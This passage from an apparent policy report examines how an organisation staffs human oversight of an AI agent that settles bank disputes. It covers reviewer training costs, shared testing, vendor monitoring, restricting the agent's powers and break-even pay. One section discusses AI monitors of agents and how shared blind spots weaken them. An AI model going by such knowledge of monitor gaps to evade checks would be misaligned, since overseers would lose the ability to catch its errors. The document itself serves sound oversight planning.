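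Hiring tends to fail when an organisation recruits for scarce technical skills and overlooks ordinary experience of the work. A data scientist who has never settled a dispute won't recognise an incorrect hotel refund. New staff also need time to learn the job. Financial examiners typically train on the job for more than a year, so a bank that recruits its testers after choosing a launch date will probably launch before they are ready.

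### Training people who already know the work

The main cost of training is the wages of people taken away from their usual jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) shows that wages make up 70% of what US private employers spend on labour. A clerk who earns $44,770 therefore costs about $64,000 a year, and four weeks of that clerk's time costs about $4,900. Training 44 experienced clerks for four weeks costs about $216,000, plus the cost of the trainers. Employing one governance lead on a salary of $151,800 costs about the same for a year.

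The four-week training estimate applies only if the clerks can already settle disputes unaided. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, customer service staff usually learn the job in two to four weeks, but those in finance and insurance may need several months. Training 44 recruits for six months each would cost about $1.4 million.

The bank should also expect some trainees to fail. There seem to be no published completion rates for programmes that train domain staff to review AI agents, so the bank has to guess. If one in five fails the final test, it needs to start with 55 people to end up with 44. It also has to train them before the agent launches, while clerks are still needed to settle customers' disputes. Training 11 clerks at a time would spread the course over 20 weeks.

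A pay rise for reviewers could cost more than the course. In the IAPP's salary survey, people who took on extra digital governance duties earned 16% more than those who didn't. If reviewers got a similar rise, the bank would pay about $450,000 more a year. Without a rise, good reviewers may leave for a competitor after the bank has trained them.

Training a clerk as a validator is a bigger step, because the job requires statistics and software testing. It might suit a few clerks who already like that sort of work. For most, a more realistic aim is to write hard test cases and mark the agent's answers while someone else designs the test.

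Training tends to fail when managers count attendance instead of testing people, or give them no time to use what they learned.

### Sharing specialists

Sharing works best for jobs that are the same everywhere. In the earlier retesting example, marking one agent's test runs by hand took 120 days a year. If ten small banks use the same agent and share that work equally, each bank's share is 12 days. Each bank still needs to test its own permissions, records and refund rules, but even if that takes another five days, its total is 17 days instead of 120.

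A few existing services show what this could look like. From 2010, the US government funded 62 regional extension centres, which helped small medical practices adopt electronic records. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, where imaging departments pool data on their AI tools' performance and compare their results with other sites. In the UK, the FCA's AI Live Testing service gives selected firms regulatory support as they test AI systems.

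None of these supplies people to review an agent's daily work. The radiology registry comes closest to shared monitoring, but it covers tools that read images, and a radiologist usually sees their output anyway. A similar registry for agents would have to collect records of actions, which contain more private data and vary more between organisations. It might take years to set up.

Sharing also means one mistake can affect every member. If the common test has no cases involving two-night hotel stays, all ten banks will miss the same fault, and each may feel reassured that the other nine passed the agent too. Members can reduce this risk by adding a few cases of their own and telling the others about any failures. They also need someone on staff who can stop the agent, because a shared tester is unlikely to be watching one small bank's refunds on weekends.

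### Paying someone else to watch

Companies that sell agents often offer to monitor them too. This monitoring is worth having because the vendor knows the system better than any customer and can compare hundreds of sites. But it's a weak check on its own, because the vendor decides what counts as an error and which cases to examine, and it could lose the contract over bad results. The vendor may also be unable to see the harm, since its records show a closed case when, for example, a bank's agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up.

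A vendor's performance figures can differ widely from a hospital's own measurements. Wong and colleagues (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021) tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, the records company, at a large Michigan hospital. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. A hospital without staff who could spot that difference would have had no reason to question Epic's scores.

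A buyer has to keep at least two kinds of employee. The first can decide cases without the agent, and regularly does so on cases the buyer selects. The second understands testing well enough to ask how the vendor chose its sample, what it left out and what has changed since. One of them needs the power to stop the agent without the vendor's agreement, and both need access to the original records as well as the vendor's monthly dashboard.

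Suppose only 0.5% of customers complain, so the vendor reports that 99.5% of the bank's disputes ended correctly. The bank's clerk checks 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds that 12 (4%) were wrong. At 10 minutes a case, the check takes one person about nine working days. The bank could repeat it every few months without building a monitoring department.

Outside firms can also supply reviewers quickly for a seasonal peak, but a contract that pays for each case rewards fast approval. The bank should test contracted reviewers with the same planted errors it uses for its own staff, and base part of the payment on careful work. If the contract replaces the bank's last experienced clerks, the bank will have nobody left who can judge the results.

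### Giving the agent less to do

Restriction is the only remedy that works within days, and it helps in different ways depending on what the organisation changes.

**Lower limits** reduce the cost of an unnoticed mistake. If the disputes bank cuts the refund limit from £200 to £50, it can reasonably check fewer of the refunds below the limit. But a person must now handle every refund between £50 and £200. The bank may need more staff overall, but if it is only short of trained reviewers, it can give those claims back to ordinary clerks.

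**Reversible actions** let people check a sample afterwards instead of approving every action beforehand. Suppose the bank turns half of its 1,600 daily escalations into provisional refunds that it can take back within ten days, and reviewers check a tenth of them at 10 minutes each. The team would shrink from 44 people to 29. Customers need to know that the money is provisional, or they may spend it.

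**Delaying approvals** reduces the number of reviewers needed outside office hours and at busy times. If refunds that need approval can wait until morning, the bank doesn't need the four extra employees it would take to keep one reviewer on duty outside office hours. It can also handle the lunchtime rush with 44 reviewers instead of 54. Urgent referrals and payments that customers are making in a shop can't be delayed this way.

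**Fewer permissions** mean fewer things to test and fewer places to search after a failure. If an agent can't change a customer's address, validators don't have to test whether a thief could use it to redirect the post. If dropping hotel claims removed a quarter of the test cases, each round of retesting would take about 22 days instead of 30.

The evidence for restriction comes mostly from reasoning of this kind, as nobody seems to have run trials that compare staffing before and after. The advantage of restriction is that an engineer can directly test a hard limit in the payment software. Restriction fails when managers grant exceptions one at a time until the agent has its old powers back, but the review team is still sized for the restricted version.

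### Whether software can replace some reviewers

An organisation can also use a second AI system, or simpler software, to monitor the agent. A monitor can read every case at any hour, and boredom doesn't make it less accurate after three hundred sound refunds. Human reviewers have done badly in experiments, so a monitor doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with them.

A monitor is most useful on cases that nobody reads. In the earlier example, the disputes agent closes 18,400 cases a day and gets about 18 wrong. A random 1% sample contains an error only about one day in six. Suppose a monitor flags half of the errors and 1% of the sound cases. Reviewers get around 193 flagged cases a day, nine of them wrong. Checking those at 10 minutes each takes seven more reviewers and finds far more errors than the random sample does.

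Replacing human review is riskier. Suppose the agent makes 46 errors a day in its escalated cases and reviewers catch 70% of them, or about 32. Then suppose the bank has a monitor read all 1,600 cases and pass on only the 400 most doubtful, which cuts the team from 44 to 17. If the monitor passes on 80% of the errors, reviewers see 37 and, at the same catch rate, catch 26. To catch 32 again, they would have to catch about 88% of the errors they see. That's possible, because errors would make up 9% of their cases instead of 3%, and they might stay more alert.

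The calculation changes if the monitor shares the agent's blind spots. If it flags only half of the errors for review, even perfect reviewers could catch no more than 23. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A monitor from a different company may therefore help less than hoped. For hotel refunds, a simple rule that compares the number of nights with the number of charges might be a better check than a second language model.

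Someone also has to check what the monitor misses, using planted errors and a random sample of the cases it cleared, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the monitor changes. This work requires the same scarce validators the bank was trying to do without. Monitoring software is therefore a good reason to slow the growth of a review team, but a bank shouldn't cut the team until these tests show that the software and reviewers together catch at least as many errors as reviewers did alone.

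### When the saving disappears

Suppose the disputes agent replaces 100 full-time posts and needs 44 reviewers, four engineers and validators, and one auditor. We assume that simpler software already handled most of the 20,000 daily disputes, because the agent would replace far more than 100 posts if clerks had settled them all by hand. We also assume that the clerks, specialists and auditor earn the US medians given earlier, and that wages are 70% of labour costs.

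The 100 clerks cost $6.4 million a year. If reviewers earn the same as clerks, the 49 people around the agent cost $3.6 million, which leaves $2.8 million. The bank has cut its posts by 51% but its labour costs by only 43%, because the specialists are expensive. Reviewers' pay has a much larger effect:

| Reviewer's pay | Net saving a year | Escalation rate at which it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $44,770, the same as a clerk | $2.8 million | About 18% |
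| $57,300, with the 28% premium for AI skills | $2.0 million | About 13.5% |
| $78,000, the same as a claims examiner | $0.7 million | About 9.5% |

At the planned escalation rate of 8%, the saving disappears when reviewers earn about $88,900, roughly double a clerk's pay. In the last row, a small rise in escalations is enough to eliminate the saving. It would also disappear if reviewers had 4.5 productive hours a day instead of 5.5, because the bank would then need 53 reviewers and lose about $0.3 million a year.

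These figures leave out the agent's software, the training, any redundancy pay and the cost of mistakes. A saving of $2.8 million over 5 million disputes a year is about 56 cents a dispute, and a saving of $0.7 million is about 14 cents, so the software has to cost less than that per dispute. The sums would be larger for a state or local government because benefits make up more of its labour costs, but the break-even escalation rates would be the same if it paid the same wages.

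A project team will usually present the first row, which assumes that reviewers are paid as clerks and that the agent escalates cases at the same rate as in the pilot. The bank should also ask for the last row. If the agent saves money only when reviewers are low-paid and rarely needed, managers will be under constant pressure to keep both pay and escalations low.

### When to wait for staff

An organisation shouldn't let an agent take an action in live cases until it can answer yes to four questions:

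1. Whenever the agent is running, can someone on duty stop it before it does more harm than the organisation could put right?
2. Have enough reviewers passed a seeded-error test to cover the busiest expected day, at the highest escalation rate that the pilot makes plausible?
3. Has someone who neither built nor sold the agent tested it on the organisation's own cases?
4. Can the staff keep the service going by hand while the agent is off?

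If any answer is no, the agent can still draft work for people who would otherwise do it themselves. The second question can also have a partial answer. If the disputes bank has trained only 20 of its 44 reviewers, they can cover about 9,200 disputes on an average day, so the bank can start with fewer than that and add more disputes as more reviewers pass the test.

The rule is stricter than necessary for actions that are easy to reverse and whose errors are soon noticed, such as booking a meeting room. A hard limit that works without anyone on duty can also be an acceptable answer to the first question, except for wrongful refusals or missed symptoms, which may never be discovered.

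Delaying the agent can also do harm, particularly where people wait months for a benefit decision or can't find a doctor. That is a good reason to start the agent on tasks that current staff can check, such as gathering the documents for a claim, but it doesn't justify letting the agent refuse claims that nobody has time to read.
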